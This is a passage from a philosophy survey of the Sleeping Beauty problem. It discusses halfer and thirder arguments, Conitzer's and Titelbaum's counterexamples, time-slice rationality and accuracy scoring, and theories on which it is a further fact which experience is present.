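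Halpern also discusses John Collins's example of a prisoner who remembers everything. The prisoner has two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other, and thinks each equally likely to be right. The light in his cell will go out at midnight if a fair coin has landed heads. Suppose the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and the light is on. If the fast clock is right, the coin must have landed tails. If the slow clock is right, it could have landed either way. These three possibilities are equally probable, so his credence in heads is 1/3. But if the fast clock is right, the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30 when it is actually 11:30, and his credence in heads at that time is 1/2.

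The prisoner can work out in advance that the average of the credences he might have at the true 11:30 is 5/12, even though his credence now is 1/2. Halpern sees nothing irrational in this, because the prisoner won't know when it is 11:30. The prisoner is also certain to see the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30 at some point, so the two pairs of readings are not alternative results of a single test.

Halpern proves that if an agent has perfect recall, the HT approach always updates her credences about the world by conditioning, even in asynchronous systems. It also satisfies a more general Reflection Principle, which requires an agent's present credence to lie within the range of credences she might have later. The Elga approach violates this principle in Beauty's case, where her credence goes from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever happens. Halpern takes this to support the HT approach. But Beauty has perfect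 recall in his model only because he leaves out the time she spends asleep, as he grants. Schwarz also favours 1/2, but in *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time* he thinks that the possible memory loss on Monday night is what makes the problem non-trivial.

Halpern's framework also gives halfers a reply to the Monday step of Elga's argument. Halpern says that Elga confuses the probability of Heads given that it is Monday with the probability of Heads once Beauty learns that it is Monday. In one of his models, the researchers sometimes tell Beauty on Monday what day it is. When they do, the HT approach gives Heads 1/2, as Elga says it should. When they don't, her credence in Heads on the supposition that it is Monday is 2/3. A halfer can therefore agree with Elga about what Beauty should think once she knows the day, without agreeing that Heads/Monday and Tails/Monday were equally probable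 before. (Halpern puts her overall credence in Heads at 1/2 when the researchers tell her nothing. If α is the chance that they tell her, his definition actually gives (1 − α) / (2 − α), which is close to 1/2 only when α is small.)

### Conitzer's two coins

For claims about the world, the HT approach and the Halfer Rule assign the same probabilities. Halpern's proof that the approach satisfies Reflection assumes perfect recall, so it does not cover Conitzer's counterexample, in which the agent forgets.

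The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday and erase her memory in between. On Monday they show her how coin one landed, and on Tuesday how coin two landed. She can't tell the coins apart, so she can't work out the day from seeing one. The two tosses give four possible worlds, each with a probability of 1/4.

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
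| Monday | sees Heads | sees Heads | sees Tails | sees Tails |
| Tuesday | sees Heads | sees Tails | sees Heads | sees Tails |

On Sunday, Beauty's credence that the two coins would land the same way was 1/2. She then wakes and sees that today's coin landed Heads. This seems to give her no evidence about whether the coins match, because the other coin is fair and independent of today's.

Under the Halfer Rule, E* is "Beauty sees Heads on at least one day". This rules out only TT and leaves HH, HT and TH with 1/3 each. The coins match only in HH, so her credence that they match falls to 1/3. By symmetry, it also falls to 1/3 if she sees Tails. A thirder avoids this problem because two of the four awakenings on which Beauty sees Heads are in HH, so a thirder's credence stays at 1/2.

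Someone who follows the Halfer Rule therefore knows on Sunday that her credence will be 1/3 on both Monday and Tuesday, even though it is 1/2 on Sunday. Conitzer thinks this violation of Reflection is more serious than the thirder's in the original problem. There the thirder can reply that it is unfair to consider Monday separately from Tuesday, since Beauty cannot tell them apart and sleeps through Tuesday after Heads. The halfer cannot give that reply here, because Beauty is awake on both days and has the same credence on both.

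Conitzer then has the experimenter tell Beauty the day a little later. If she has seen Heads and it is Monday, only HH and HT remain, and the rule returns her credence to 1/2. Her credence also returns to 1/2 if it is Tuesday. So while her credence is 1/3, she knows that hearing the day will move it to 1/2, whichever day it is. She does not fall asleep or forget anything in between.

The rule has a further problem if Beauty uses all her evidence. The strongest uncentred proposition her evidence then entails is that an awakening with exactly this experience occurs, which is what Neal's method conditions on. Let p be the probability that any given awakening matches this one in every detail apart from the coin, and suppose that whether one awakening matches is independent of whether the others do.

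P(the coins match) = (2 − p) / (4 − p)

If p is 1, this is Conitzer's 1/3. If p is tiny, as it would be for a human sleeper, the result is almost 1/2 and the case is no longer a counterexample. But Neal showed that in the original problem the same details bring her credence in Heads close to 1/3, so the Halfer Rule would no longer support halfers there.

Other versions of halfing can avoid the counterexample, but Conitzer raises a difficulty for them by changing the experiment so that the researchers wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin has landed Heads. He argues that any reasonable halfer must now give HH, HT and TH a credence of 1/3 each. The only reason to favour HH is that it contains more awakenings, which is a thirder's reason. So a halfer who answers 1/2 in the first experiment has to explain why sleeping through the Tails days changes what Beauty should believe on the Heads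 days.

One explanation is that Beauty should treat her present awakening as randomly selected from all her awakenings in the actual world. In the first experiment, such an awakening is certain to show Heads in HH and has a 1/2 chance of showing Heads in HT and in TH.

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2

In the second experiment every awakening shows Heads, so the result is 1/3. This rule is the Self-Sampling Assumption with Beauty's own awakenings as the reference class. In the original problem it gives 1/2 on waking and 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, which are Lewis's answers. Conitzer adds that in a case described by John Pittard, the rule leads two participants with the same information to different credences, and that someone could make money by betting with both. Pittard accepts the disagreement.

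### Titelbaum's second toss

In 2012 Michael Titelbaum published another example that he thought was a problem for double halfers. The researchers toss a coin on Monday to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday, as usual. They also toss a coin on Tuesday, but its result affects nothing. Beauty wakes, not knowing the day, and Titelbaum asks how confident she should be that today's toss will land heads.

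Today's toss lands heads if it is Monday and the Monday toss lands heads, or if it is Tuesday and the Tuesday toss lands heads. A halfer gives the first case a probability of 1/2, because Beauty could not be awake on Tuesday if the Monday toss landed heads. The second case must also have some probability. If the halfer gives Tails/Tuesday 1/4, the second case has a probability of 1/8.

Halfer: 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8

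Thirder: 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2

Titelbaum imagines that the experimenters let Beauty hold the coin and even toss it herself. She knows that it is fair and that nobody has tossed it yet, but halfers say she should be more than 50% confident of heads. This is also a problem for Lewis, but he had already accepted a similar result, whereas double halfers gave up conditioning on the day precisely to avoid such results. Double halfers also face another failure of Reflection. A double halfer's credence in heads for today's toss is 5/8, but it will fall to 1/2 when she learns the day, whichever day it is. Lewis avoids this failure because his credence would become 2/3 on Monday or 1/2 on Tuesday, and these average to 5/8 when weighted by his credences of 3/4 and 1/4 in the two days.

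Pust agrees that the halfer must answer more than 1/2, but he does not think this is a special problem for the halfer. Titelbaum argues from the chance that a fair coin lands heads to a credence of 1/2. Pust points out that Beauty also knows chances for the experiment as a whole. There is a 1/2 chance that she is awake for just one toss and it lands heads, a 1/4 chance that she is awake for one heads and one tails, and a 1/4 chance that she is awake for no heads. If she bases her credence on these, she gets 1/2 + 1/8, or 5/8. When two sets of chances conflict, the usual advice is to rely on the more specific one. Neither is more specific here, since one concerns tosses and the other whole experiments. Pust concludes that the known chances support neither answer.

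Ackermans (2025) replies in *A double-halfer embarrassment* that only one of the two inferences has to be wrong. The second assumes that Beauty's credence in heads for the Monday toss is 1/2, which is what halfers and thirders disagree about. Since Beauty is awake today, she knows that either it is Monday or the Monday toss landed tails. Ackermans argues that this is relevant to the Monday toss, whereas Beauty has no comparable evidence about today's toss. Thirders also have other arguments for their view, so they do not need to derive it from chances.

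Ackermans uses the lucid dreamer again to show that being awake is relevant. Ackermans argues that Pust's worry about conditioning on "today" need not arise, because it is enough to compare an agent who has the evidence with one who lacks it, even if they live in different possible worlds. Ackermans concedes that this argument may not be conclusive, and a halfer who rejected the dreaming argument will probably reject this one too. But Pust's reply at best leaves the two sides evenly matched, and it gives double halfers no positive reason to prefer 5/8.

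### Which halfers escape

Titelbaum's sum uses the halfer's credence of 1/2 in "Heads and it is Monday". Peter J. Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, lowers it to 1/3 while keeping 1/2 for Heads. He can do this because he denies that an uncentred proposition is just a special kind of centred one. This could block Titelbaum's derivation, but it has the drawback that Beauty is less confident of "Heads and it is Monday" than of Heads, even though she knows that if the coin landed Heads then it is Monday.

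Another option is to refuse to assign a probability to "today is Monday". *Perspective Reasoning and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, a forum post, does this and claims to avoid Titelbaum's result. This refusal would not save the Halfer Rule from Conitzer's example, which uses probabilities only for the coins, not for the day.

Steadfast halfers say instead that Beauty should wake up certain that it is Monday. On Sunday she was sure that she would next wake on a Monday, and they think she should keep this belief along with her credence in Heads. This avoids the difficulties above. She learns nothing new when she is told that it is Monday, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. She takes today's toss to be the Monday toss. In Conitzer's example she takes the coin she sees to be coin one, so her credence that the coins match is also 1/2. But after Tails she will also wake up on Tuesday, wrongly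 certain that it is Monday. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, rejects steadfast halfing for this reason, since the average accuracy he wants to maximise covers both awakenings.

Button and colleagues claim to refute every version of the halfer view. In their example, Beauty still wakes twice after Tails, but after Heads a second fair coin decides whether she wakes only on Monday or only on Tuesday. The halfer should still answer 1/2, since it hardly matters which day the researchers choose. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she can rule out Heads with a Tuesday awakening, which had a probability of 1/4. The remaining possibilities, Tails and Heads with a Monday awakening, had probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, so her credence in Heads should now be 1/3. The same holds if she learns that it is Tuesday. The halfer therefore answers 1/2 while knowing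 that she would answer 1/3 if she knew the day, whichever day it was.

This violates what Button and colleagues call the Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle, which says that if an agent would give A probability r whether she learned that C is true or that C is false, she should give A probability r now. The principle compares what she would believe given different information, not what she believes at different times, so they can accept it and still reject Reflection.

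The Halfer Rule gives exactly the figures in this argument, so its followers cannot avoid the conclusion, but a halfer who treats her awakening as a random selection can. After Tails there is only a 1/2 chance of selecting the Monday awakening, so when she learns that it is Monday, she gives Heads and Tails 1/4 each before rescaling, and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. But on Sunday she could already give "Beauty is awake on Monday" a probability of 3/4, and ordinary conditioning on that sentence gives Heads 1/3. Halpern's two approaches also agree on 1/3, because on Monday she knows the time and has forgotten nothing. It is hard to see why she should depart from ordinary conditioning here.

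Schwarz himself defends 1/2, although he agrees with thirders that, given what Beauty knows on Monday morning, the probability of Heads is 1/3. He thinks she should have a credence of 1/2 because this is the best way for an agent who may lose information to update the beliefs she had on Sunday. In his blog post *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, he says that the answer depends on whether there are genuine norms about how a person's beliefs at one time should relate to her beliefs at another. If there are, he considers 1/2 the most plausible answer, and if there are not, the answer is 1/3.

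## The view that rational belief must not depend on theories of personal identity

Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) argues that no basic norms connect a person's beliefs at one time with her beliefs at another. According to Schwarz, that would mean answering 1/3, but David Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* (2020) argues that anyone who agrees with Hedden should answer 1/2.

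Hedden compares a physicist who holds four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day, without learning anything new in between, with a physics conference whose attendees hold at least as many among them. The physicist seems irrational and the attendees don't. Hedden thinks the difference lies in the evidence, rather than in a requirement to keep one's beliefs in line with one's own earlier beliefs but not with other people's. The attendees presumably have different evidence, and if they all had the same evidence, they ought to agree too.

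He calls a person as she is at one time a time-slice, and he holds that the requirements of rationality apply to time-slices. (He does not claim that a person is literally made up of them.) His view combines two theses:

- Synchronicity: a person's past and future beliefs bear on what she should believe now only through their effects on her present state of mind.
- Impartiality: when she works out what to believe, her opinions about what she thinks at other times have the same role as her opinions about what other people think.

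### Evidence at a single time

Hedden's main argument uses a machine that scans a traveller in New York, vaporises her, and builds one exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether the traveller survives as one of the copies, as both or as neither. Suppose the copy in Los Angeles learns something new. Hedden thinks we can say what she should believe once we know her total evidence, without first settling whether she is the traveller. Standard conditioning does not allow this, because it requires an agent to start from her own old credences. If the copy is not the traveller, she has no old credences, and under this rule she may start from any reasonable ones. Builes uses the name No Reference for the intuition behind this argument, that the requirements of rationality should not mention personal identity over time.

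One could replace identity in the rule with psychological continuity. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, and that it is hard to see how a formula could tie an agent to earlier credences to a matching degree. He also doesn't see why continuity with an earlier person should matter when the aim is to believe what the evidence supports. He still allows facts about identity to count as evidence, because they can be part of what you know. For example, if two people seem to have told you the same thing, and you learn that they were one person, their testimony should usually count for less.

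His other argument is that what a person should believe depends on her present perspective. He borrows a case from Frank Arntzenius, in which the guardians of Shangri La toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, then when she arrives they replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains. If she goes by the mountains, she is certain of her route on the way, but once she arrives her credence that she came by the mountains should drop to 1/2, even though nobody has altered her memory. Ordinary conditioning leaves her certain, since she has learned nothing new that bears on the route.

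Hedden therefore replaces conditioning with a rule about one time only, where E is everything the agent knows at that time.

credence now in H = P(H | E)

P stands for the credences it would be rational to have before any evidence. Hedden's view that there is exactly one rational P is controversial, but it lets him explain why the fickle physicist is irrational without appealing to the physicist's earlier beliefs. He also replaces the Reflection Principle with a rule of deferring to experts, where an expert is anyone the agent takes to be rational and to have strictly more evidence than she does. On Sunday, Beauty need not regard her Monday self as an expert, because that self will no longer know what day it is.

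A time-slicer therefore cannot argue that Beauty should keep her Sunday credence of 1/2. But a time-slicer can answer the standard objection to double halfers. Elga and Lewis both assumed that Beauty's credence in Heads must rise when she learns that it is Monday, so each could accept 1/2 either before she learns this or after, but not both. Builes points out that a time-slicer can accept 1/2 at both times, because the assumption concerns how credences at different times must fit together.

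Hedden's own rule does not by itself bring the assumption back. It would if Beauty's evidence only accumulated, but her morning evidence includes, as Bostrom noted, "nobody has told me that it is Monday", and in the evening she knows that somebody has. The positions compatible with her evening evidence are not a subset of those compatible with her morning evidence, so the rule alone does not fix how her morning and evening credences are related.

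### Adding up and averaging

This shows at most that a time-slicer may be a double halfer. Builes's argument that she must be one relies on accuracy, which he measures with the Brier score. The score is the squared distance between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If Beauty has credence h in Heads, her score is (1 − h)² after Heads and h² after Tails, and lower is better. The squaring matters because if the score were the plain distance, anyone whose credence was not exactly 1/2 would expect to do best by moving it to 0 or 1.

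If the coin lands Tails, Beauty has the same credence on two occasions. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, observe that one can either add or average its inaccuracy scores from the two occasions.

Expected total = ½(1 − h)² + ½(h² + h²)

Expected average = ½(1 − h)² + ½h²

The slope of the first expression is 3h − 1, so the expected total is lowest when h is 1/3. The slope of the second is 2h − 1, so the expected average is lowest when h is 1/2.

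| Credence in Heads | Expected total | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The forum post *Sleeping Beauty: an Accuracy-based Approach* points out that the results hold for every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score. A score is strictly proper if an agent always expects her own credence to do better than any other.

Kierland and Monton think that Beauty may pursue either goal, so that 1/3 and 1/2 are both permissible. If she knows that it is Monday, there is only one awakening to score whether the coin landed heads or tails, so on their calculation both goals give 1/2 rather than Lewis's 2/3.

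### Duplicating Beauty

Builes finds a reason to prefer one of the goals in a variant that Kierland and Monton also discuss. The experimenters wake Beauty on Monday and then let her go. That night they toss a coin. If it lands Tails, they create an exact duplicate of her, who wakes on Tuesday to the same experience that Beauty had on Monday. A woman who knows these rules cannot tell on waking whether she is Beauty or the duplicate.

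Suppose she wants to minimise her own total inaccuracy. Even after Tails, only one of the two awakenings is hers, whichever woman she is. Her expected total is therefore ½(1 − h)² + ½h², and she should answer 1/2. In the original problem the same goal gave 1/3. Someone with this goal has to know whether the woman who wakes on Tuesday is the woman who woke on Monday, which No Reference forbids. Minimising average inaccuracy gives 1/2 whoever wakes on Tuesday, because the average covers all the awakenings that might be the present one, and after Tails there are two of these in both cases.

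Builes adds that averaging is the natural goal for a time-slice, which should care only about its own accuracy. Since it does not know which time-slice it is, its best estimate of its own inaccuracy in a given world is the average over the candidates. He compares it to a selfish person choosing between two societies without knowing who she will be in either. One society has three members with utilities of 10, 20 and 30, and the other has two members with 25 each. The first has the higher total, but she should choose the second, because she can expect 25 there and only 20 in the first.

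The average weights the candidates equally because Builes assumes Elga's principle of indifference, under which an agent divides her credence in a world equally among the positions she might occupy in it. Kierland and Monton take the idea of duplication from Elga's later paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief*. In duplicate cases the principle divides credence among positions that belong to different people, so it is already neutral about identity. But it determines only how Beauty splits her credence in Tails between Monday and Tuesday. Halfers and thirders can both accept that split, because they disagree about how much credence Tails should get.

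### Counting everyone's awakenings

A thirder can also be neutral about identity by adding up the inaccuracy of every awakening that matches her own, whoever has it. Kierland and Monton note that this gives 1/3 in Duplicating Beauty, as it does in the original case. Impartiality requires Beauty to treat the Tuesday awakening the same way whether or not it is hers. She can do that by caring about the accuracy of both awakenings or of only the present one. The duplicate case therefore rules out only the thirder who counts just her own awakenings.

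Kierland and Monton object that an agent who wants true beliefs should not make her own less accurate to improve other people's. She might have an ethical reason to do so. If the experimenters would cause each woman pain in proportion to her inaccuracy, a utilitarian Beauty would want a credence of 1/3. Schwarz adds that total accuracy gives odd results when the number of people varies, because if scores are positive, a crowd of badly mistaken people can have a better total than one well-informed person. The impartial thirder can reply that Beauty's credence has no effect on how many awakenings there are, so she never has to make that comparison.

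The same reasoning faces a more serious difficulty in other cases. It implies that if Tails produces 999 duplicates, Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/1000, and that it should be below 1 per cent even if the coin lands Heads nine times out of ten. Kierland and Monton also consider the hypothesis that the world splits into a billion duplicate worlds every second. Someone who gave this a credence of one in a million would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure of it a second later. Arntzenius, a thirder about duplicates, told them that he gives such hypotheses a credence of zero. They find this unreasonable, because conditioning could then never raise his credence, even if God came to earth and announced that the world was splitting.

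Leitgeb's (2010) *Sleeping Beauty and Eternal Recurrence* gives a cosmological version. As Builes tells it, a chance event just after the Big Bang decided whether the universe would expand forever or endlessly expand and contract, repeating its history each time. Let c be the chance of repetition, and suppose first that a repeating history would happen n times.

credence in repetition = nc / (nc + 1 − c)

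If c is 1/2 and n is 99, this is 99 per cent. As n grows, it approaches 100 per cent for any c above zero. Leitgeb concludes that thirders must be certain of eternal recurrence, even without astronomical evidence. Builes cites two similar arguments. Meacham argues that thirders should become certain that they are brains in vats if they start with any credence in a world that keeps producing such brains. Bradley argues that each quantum measurement, whatever its result, should make thirders more confident that the universe branches.

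Not every thirder would regard these results as refutations, since Neal accepts a similar conclusion about some cosmological theories.

### Counting only one's own

A thirder who gives up time-slice rationality can avoid Leitgeb's conclusion. If she adds up only her own inaccuracies, and the people in other cycles of the universe are not her, recurrence adds no awakenings for her to count. Her credence in recurrence stays at 1/2, and she can still answer 1/3 in the original problem. Builes regards this as a powerful reason for thirders to reject the time-slice view.

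Counting only the agent's own awakenings does not help in every case, however. Jäger (2021), in *Immortal Beauty*, argues that thirders should be confident of their own reincarnation in a scenario modelled on Beauty's. The additional lives in that scenario belong to the agent herself, so the restriction would not exclude them.

This thirder also needs a view about personal identity before she can settle her credence about the coin. Builes illustrates the problem with a surgeon who, after Tails, replaces some percentage of Beauty's body with exact duplicate parts on Monday night. If the surgeon replaces nothing, Beauty wakes again on Tuesday, whereas a duplicate wakes if the surgeon replaces everything. At 50 per cent, Beauty may be unsure whether the woman who wakes on Tuesday would be her. Let q be her credence that the woman would be her. The inaccuracy on Tuesday then counts towards Beauty's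 own total with probability q, and the credence that minimises her expected total is as follows:

h = 1 / (2 + q)

If q is 1/2, her credence in Heads should be 2/5. If she then reads journal articles on personal identity on Monday morning and q falls to 1/4, her credence in Heads rises to 4/9. Builes finds it absurd that anyone could learn about a fair coin by reading about personal identity. His own figures differ because he averages the answers 1/3 and 1/2, which gives 5/12 before the reading and 11/24 after it. He prints 3/8 for the second figure because he swapped the weights.

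She could instead say that the answer depends on whether the Tuesday woman really is Beauty, whatever Beauty thinks. Beauty's credence would then not change as she read, but she might have no way to find out what it should be.

### What the averaging argument assumes

Builes's calculation multiplies the score in each world by 1/2 because that is the chance of each result of the toss. But a thirder who has just woken thinks she is twice as likely to be in the Tails world as in the Heads world. If she uses her own credences as weights, her expected inaccuracy for the present awakening is ⅓(1 − h)² + ⅔h², which is lowest when h, her credence in Heads, is 1/3. She can agree that a time-slice should care only about its own accuracy and still answer 1/3. Under any strictly proper score, expected inaccuracy is lowest when her credences match the weights, so the argument works only if the weights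 should be the chances, which thirders deny.

Builes's reply to Titelbaum makes this reliance on chances awkward. Double halfers must assign heads on today's toss a probability above 1/2, and Builes grants that this is a strong objection to those who mainly want to match their credences to the chances. He says that time-slicers have a different motive, an impersonal theory of rational belief, but the answer of 1/2 came from the chances and not from impersonality.

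Schwarz's argument for 1/3 also uses only Beauty's present evidence. As in the lucid-dream argument, she starts from four equally probable combinations of coin and day, and being awake rules out Heads/Tuesday. The argument doesn't refer to her Sunday credence or to who she is, so a time-slicer can accept it.

The same reasoning can distinguish Sleeping Beauty from Duplicating Beauty without mentioning identity. Schwarz describes a machine that will teleport a man to one moon if a coin lands heads and to two moons if it lands tails. After heads there is nobody on the second moon, so the man has no fourth possibility to rule out when he wakes, and Schwarz thinks the man's evidence arguably supports 1/2. Builes's duplicate likewise does not exist after heads. If the experimenters created the duplicate either way but woke her only after tails, there would be a fourth possibility to rule out,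 and the answer would again be 1/3.

This gives thirders another way to resist Leitgeb, because the people in later cycles do not exist if the universe never repeats. Thirders would have to explain why it matters so much whether the person missing on Tuesday is asleep or was never there. But this is not a question about personal identity, and Builes's case against thirders depends on their having no other way to resist Leitgeb.

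Averaging need not lead to double halfing either. Builes averages over the positions that fit Beauty's present evidence. When she learns that it is Monday, only one position remains in each world, and it gets that world's full weight of 1/2. Schwarz averages over all the positions in which Beauty on Sunday will next update. Tails/Monday then keeps its weight of 1/4 against 1/2 for Heads/Monday, so her credence in Heads becomes Lewis's 2/3. A time-slicer has a reason to prefer Builes's method, since it does not look back to Sunday. But in general his method amounts to the Halfer Rule, so it is open to Conitzer's two-coin counterexample, which Schwarz's method avoids.

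### Critics of the time-slice view

Podgorski (2016) attacks Synchronicity, arguing that mental processes such as reasoning take time and have their own norms. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds Podgorski's examples unconvincing, but he would allow norms for processes if they derive from more basic norms about single times. Podgorski considers Impartiality well-motivated and does not dispute it.

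The defence of double halfers against Elga and Lewis needs Synchronicity, but Impartiality is enough to rule out answering 1/3 in Beauty's original problem and 1/2 in the duplication case merely because the duplicate is someone else. Kierland and Monton permit that combination, so an agent who refuses to take sides about personal identity has fewer answers open to her than they allow. She can still answer 1/3 in both cases or 1/2 in both, depending on whether she goes by the number of matching awakenings, the chances or her present evidence.

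She also can't ignore identity altogether. One agent who believes both a claim and its negation is irrational, but two agents can disagree without either being irrational, so she has to know which beliefs belong to a single agent at a given time. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden discusses cases where this is unclear. He concludes that there are far more agents than we usually recognise, and that which of them are worth attending to depends on our purposes in calling things rational.

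The No Reference principle applies only to the relation that makes different time-slices stages of the same person. Someone could accept it and still think that one time-slice differs from all the others because only its experience is present.

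## The view that it is a further fact which experience is present

Someone reading can list many other experiences happening at the same time, such as a neighbour's toothache or a stranger's breakfast in Australia, as well as her own experiences from last week and next year. They may all be equally real, and each is vivid to whoever has it at the time. But only the experience of reading seems to be present, or "live". A complete physical description of the world would cover all the brains involved without singling out one as the place where experience is live. Some philosophers conclude that it is a further fact which experience is present, meaning that the physical facts do not fix it.

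If it is a further fact which experience is present, Beauty may have evidence that the arguments for 1/2 and 1/3 have so far left out. When she wakes, one of her awakenings is the present experience. Whether this helps her judge how the coin landed depends on how likely it was after Heads and after Tails.

### Presence without "to me"

Caspar Hare defends a version of this view, which he calls egocentric presentism, in *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects* (2009). Everyone agrees that my itch is present relative to me and that yours is present relative to you. According to *Are You Special?*, Markosian's review of the book, Hare adds that some experiences are also present *simpliciter*, meaning present in a way that is not relative to anyone. On his view, only one subject's experiences, and the things she perceives, have this property. Hare accepts that other people exist and have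 their own thoughts and pains, so he is not a solipsist in the usual sense.

Hare takes himself to be the special subject, but he encourages each reader to think that she is. McDaniel (2012), in *Caspar Hare, On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects*, explains how Hare uses points of view to avoid the apparent contradiction. From each person's point of view, only that person's experiences are present, and we judge what a person says about presence by whether it is true from that person's point of view. "I" then means roughly "the one with present experiences". Hare thinks that the one with present experiences could have been someone else, and could be different people at different times.

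Hare's motivation is partly ethical. Most of us would rather that boiling water scalded a stranger's hand than our own, and we also want there to be less pain in the world. These preferences can conflict if everyone's pain is equally bad, but they need not if present pain is worse than absent pain. His other main argument is about personal identity. Surgeons replace Adam's brain with a crude silicon device and create a duplicate of Adam in the next room. When Hare considers the case from outside, he is convinced that Adam cannot be the patient with the silicon brain. But when he imagines being Adam before the operation, it seems to him that he might wake up with that patient's experiences, or with the duplicate's. He reconciles these intuitions by treating "what will happen to Adam?" and "where will the present experiences be?" as different questions, so presence could move to someone who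 isn't Adam.

Markosian is not persuaded by either argument. He does not think that wanting one's preferences to be consistent is a reason to believe a metaphysical theory, and he suggests that Adam could be unsure which theory of personal identity is true. He also asks why presence should belong to this person's experiences and not to someone else's, and he finds it hard to see how Hare could answer.

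Benj Hellie asks much the same question, but he uses it against theories that treat all subjects alike. In a 2013 discussion of David Chalmers's work on consciousness, he asks why, of all the subjects there are, the one whose experiences are live is the one corresponding to the human being Benj Hellie. He calls this the "vertiginous question", and each reader can ask it using their own name. He thinks Chalmers's account does not adequately capture the fact that we encounter consciousness from inside one point of view.

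J. J. Valberg starts from what he calls the personal horizon, within which everything in a person's experience appears. He insists that my horizon is *the* horizon, not just one among many. In one of his examples, he dreams that he sees the world through someone else's eyes while Valberg is another character in the dream. He takes this to show that the human being at the centre of the horizon need not be Valberg. He concludes that it makes sense to suppose that a different human being was "me" in the past, or will be in the future.

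In *Subjectivism and the Mental*, Merlo makes the claim about facts in general. He argues that just as a proposition can be true now without being true at all times, it can be true without qualification without being true from every point of view. He thinks that facts about who has which mental states are like this. On his view, reality itself varies from one subject to another, not just people's opinions or perspectives. He calls one point of view "firstpersonal", and what is true from it is true without qualification. Merlo presents his view as a rival to Hare's, though both hold that one's own mental states have a special status.

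These theories separate presence from personal identity. In the Sleeping Beauty case, two people could agree that the woman who wakes on Tuesday is the woman who woke on Monday and still disagree about whether both awakenings are present.

### Fonda and the simulation

In *A Puzzle about Further Facts*, Conitzer (2018) asks whether anyone could be justified in believing in further facts of this kind. He describes three cases about a woman called Fonda.

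In Case A, Fonda finds a monitor in a computer lab that shows a simulated world through the eyes of one of its inhabitants, Alpha. She watches until she has learned the simulated laws of physics. Then she realizes that the computer must also be running code that controls the display. A programmer could change that code to swap red and blue, show another agent's view, or show nothing, without changing the simulated physics. So there are further facts about this world beyond its laws and initial conditions.

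In Case B, Fonda puts on one of the lab's virtual reality headsets and sees the simulated world from Alpha's perspective. She becomes so absorbed that she forgets everything outside the simulation, including who she is and what colour grass is. She learns the simulated physics as before. Then she wonders why *this* perspective appears and not another agent's, and concludes that there must be further facts about her world.

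In Case C, Fonda goes for a walk in the ordinary world, with no lab. She knows her physics and reasons in the same way.

Conitzer asks in which cases her reasoning is sound. This is not the same as asking whether her conclusion is true, since people can give bad arguments for true conclusions. He lists four verdicts, at least one of which must be right:

1. Her reasoning is not sound in Case A.
2. It is sound in Case A but not in Case B.
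3. It is sound in Case B but not in Case C.
4. It is sound in Case C.

Someone who chooses the fourth verdict already believes that we can infer further facts about our own world. Conitzer has little to add about that view, so he asks which of the other three is most plausible if the fourth is wrong.

He finds the first the least appealing. The display does need code of its own, since a program without the line that prints its result can run correctly and show nothing. "Physical" here refers to the physics of the simulation, which excludes the monitor and Fonda's eyes. A critic could object that these are physical too, and that a broad enough physics would leave nothing further to explain. By the same reasoning, though, someone who believed in souls outside the universe could count the souls as physical and claim to have no further facts either.

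The third verdict requires Fonda's evidence in Case B to differ from her evidence in Case C. Conitzer thinks we can remove any such difference by adjusting Case B. If it matters that she only watches, we can let her control what Alpha does. If it matters that nothing in the simulation could be producing her thoughts, we can give the agents simulated brains, scan Fonda's real brain in the lab, and copy its activity into Alpha's.

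That leaves the second verdict, which he favours while admitting that the argument for it is incomplete. Fonda no longer knows about the display code in Case B, so a sceptic about further facts has replies that would have been hopeless in Case A. The sceptic can say that, for all Fonda knows, the colour the sky appears to her follows from the laws of her universe. This reply works less well for perspective. Alpha is one of many similar agents and the simulated laws treat them all alike, so the laws could hardly single out Alpha's view as the one that appears. The sceptic has to say instead that, for all Fonda knows, she is Alpha, and that only Alpha's view could appear to Alpha. If Fonda remembered that she was in a simulation, but nothing else about the world outside, her reasoning would be sound again.

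Case B is an extreme example of imperfect recall. Before Fonda put on the headset, she could have established that it was a further fact which perspective was on display. Afterwards she cannot, although it is still true. A sceptic who applied the usual arguments against further facts to Fonda's world would reach a false conclusion. If our evidence is no better than hers, the same arguments cannot make us certain that our own world has no further facts. Conitzer concludes that the sceptic can show at most that we have no good reason to believe in them.

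### A privileged self and a privileged now

The experiences I had yesterday aren't present either, so presence seems to pick out a time as well as a person. A-theorists hold that one time is objectively now, and B-theorists hold that all times have the same status. Most A-theorists don't privilege any one person, but Conitzer (2020) argues in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective* that they should, because the usual reasons for believing in a privileged now support a privileged "I" just as well.

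One of those reasons is that my current experience of writing seems present in a way that yesterday's trip through airport security does not. The A-theorist adds that it is present without qualification, and not just present *at 5:50 this afternoon*, as anything happening at that time would be. Conitzer replies that his friend David's breakfast in Australia is not present without qualification either, even if David is eating it right now. The A-theorist may answer that the breakfast is present, only not "to me", but this adds the kind of qualification she refused to accept for times. Conitzer also argues that only an experience can be present in this sense. He can't imagine what it would be for a chair to be present in this way, as opposed to someone's experience of the chair.

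Grammar may seem to favour the A-theorist, because we can say "David is eating breakfast" without adding "now" but can't drop the "I" from "I went through security". Conitzer thinks this only reflects what people usually talk about. In his planner he writes "attend faculty meeting at noon", which leaves out the person but has to include the time.

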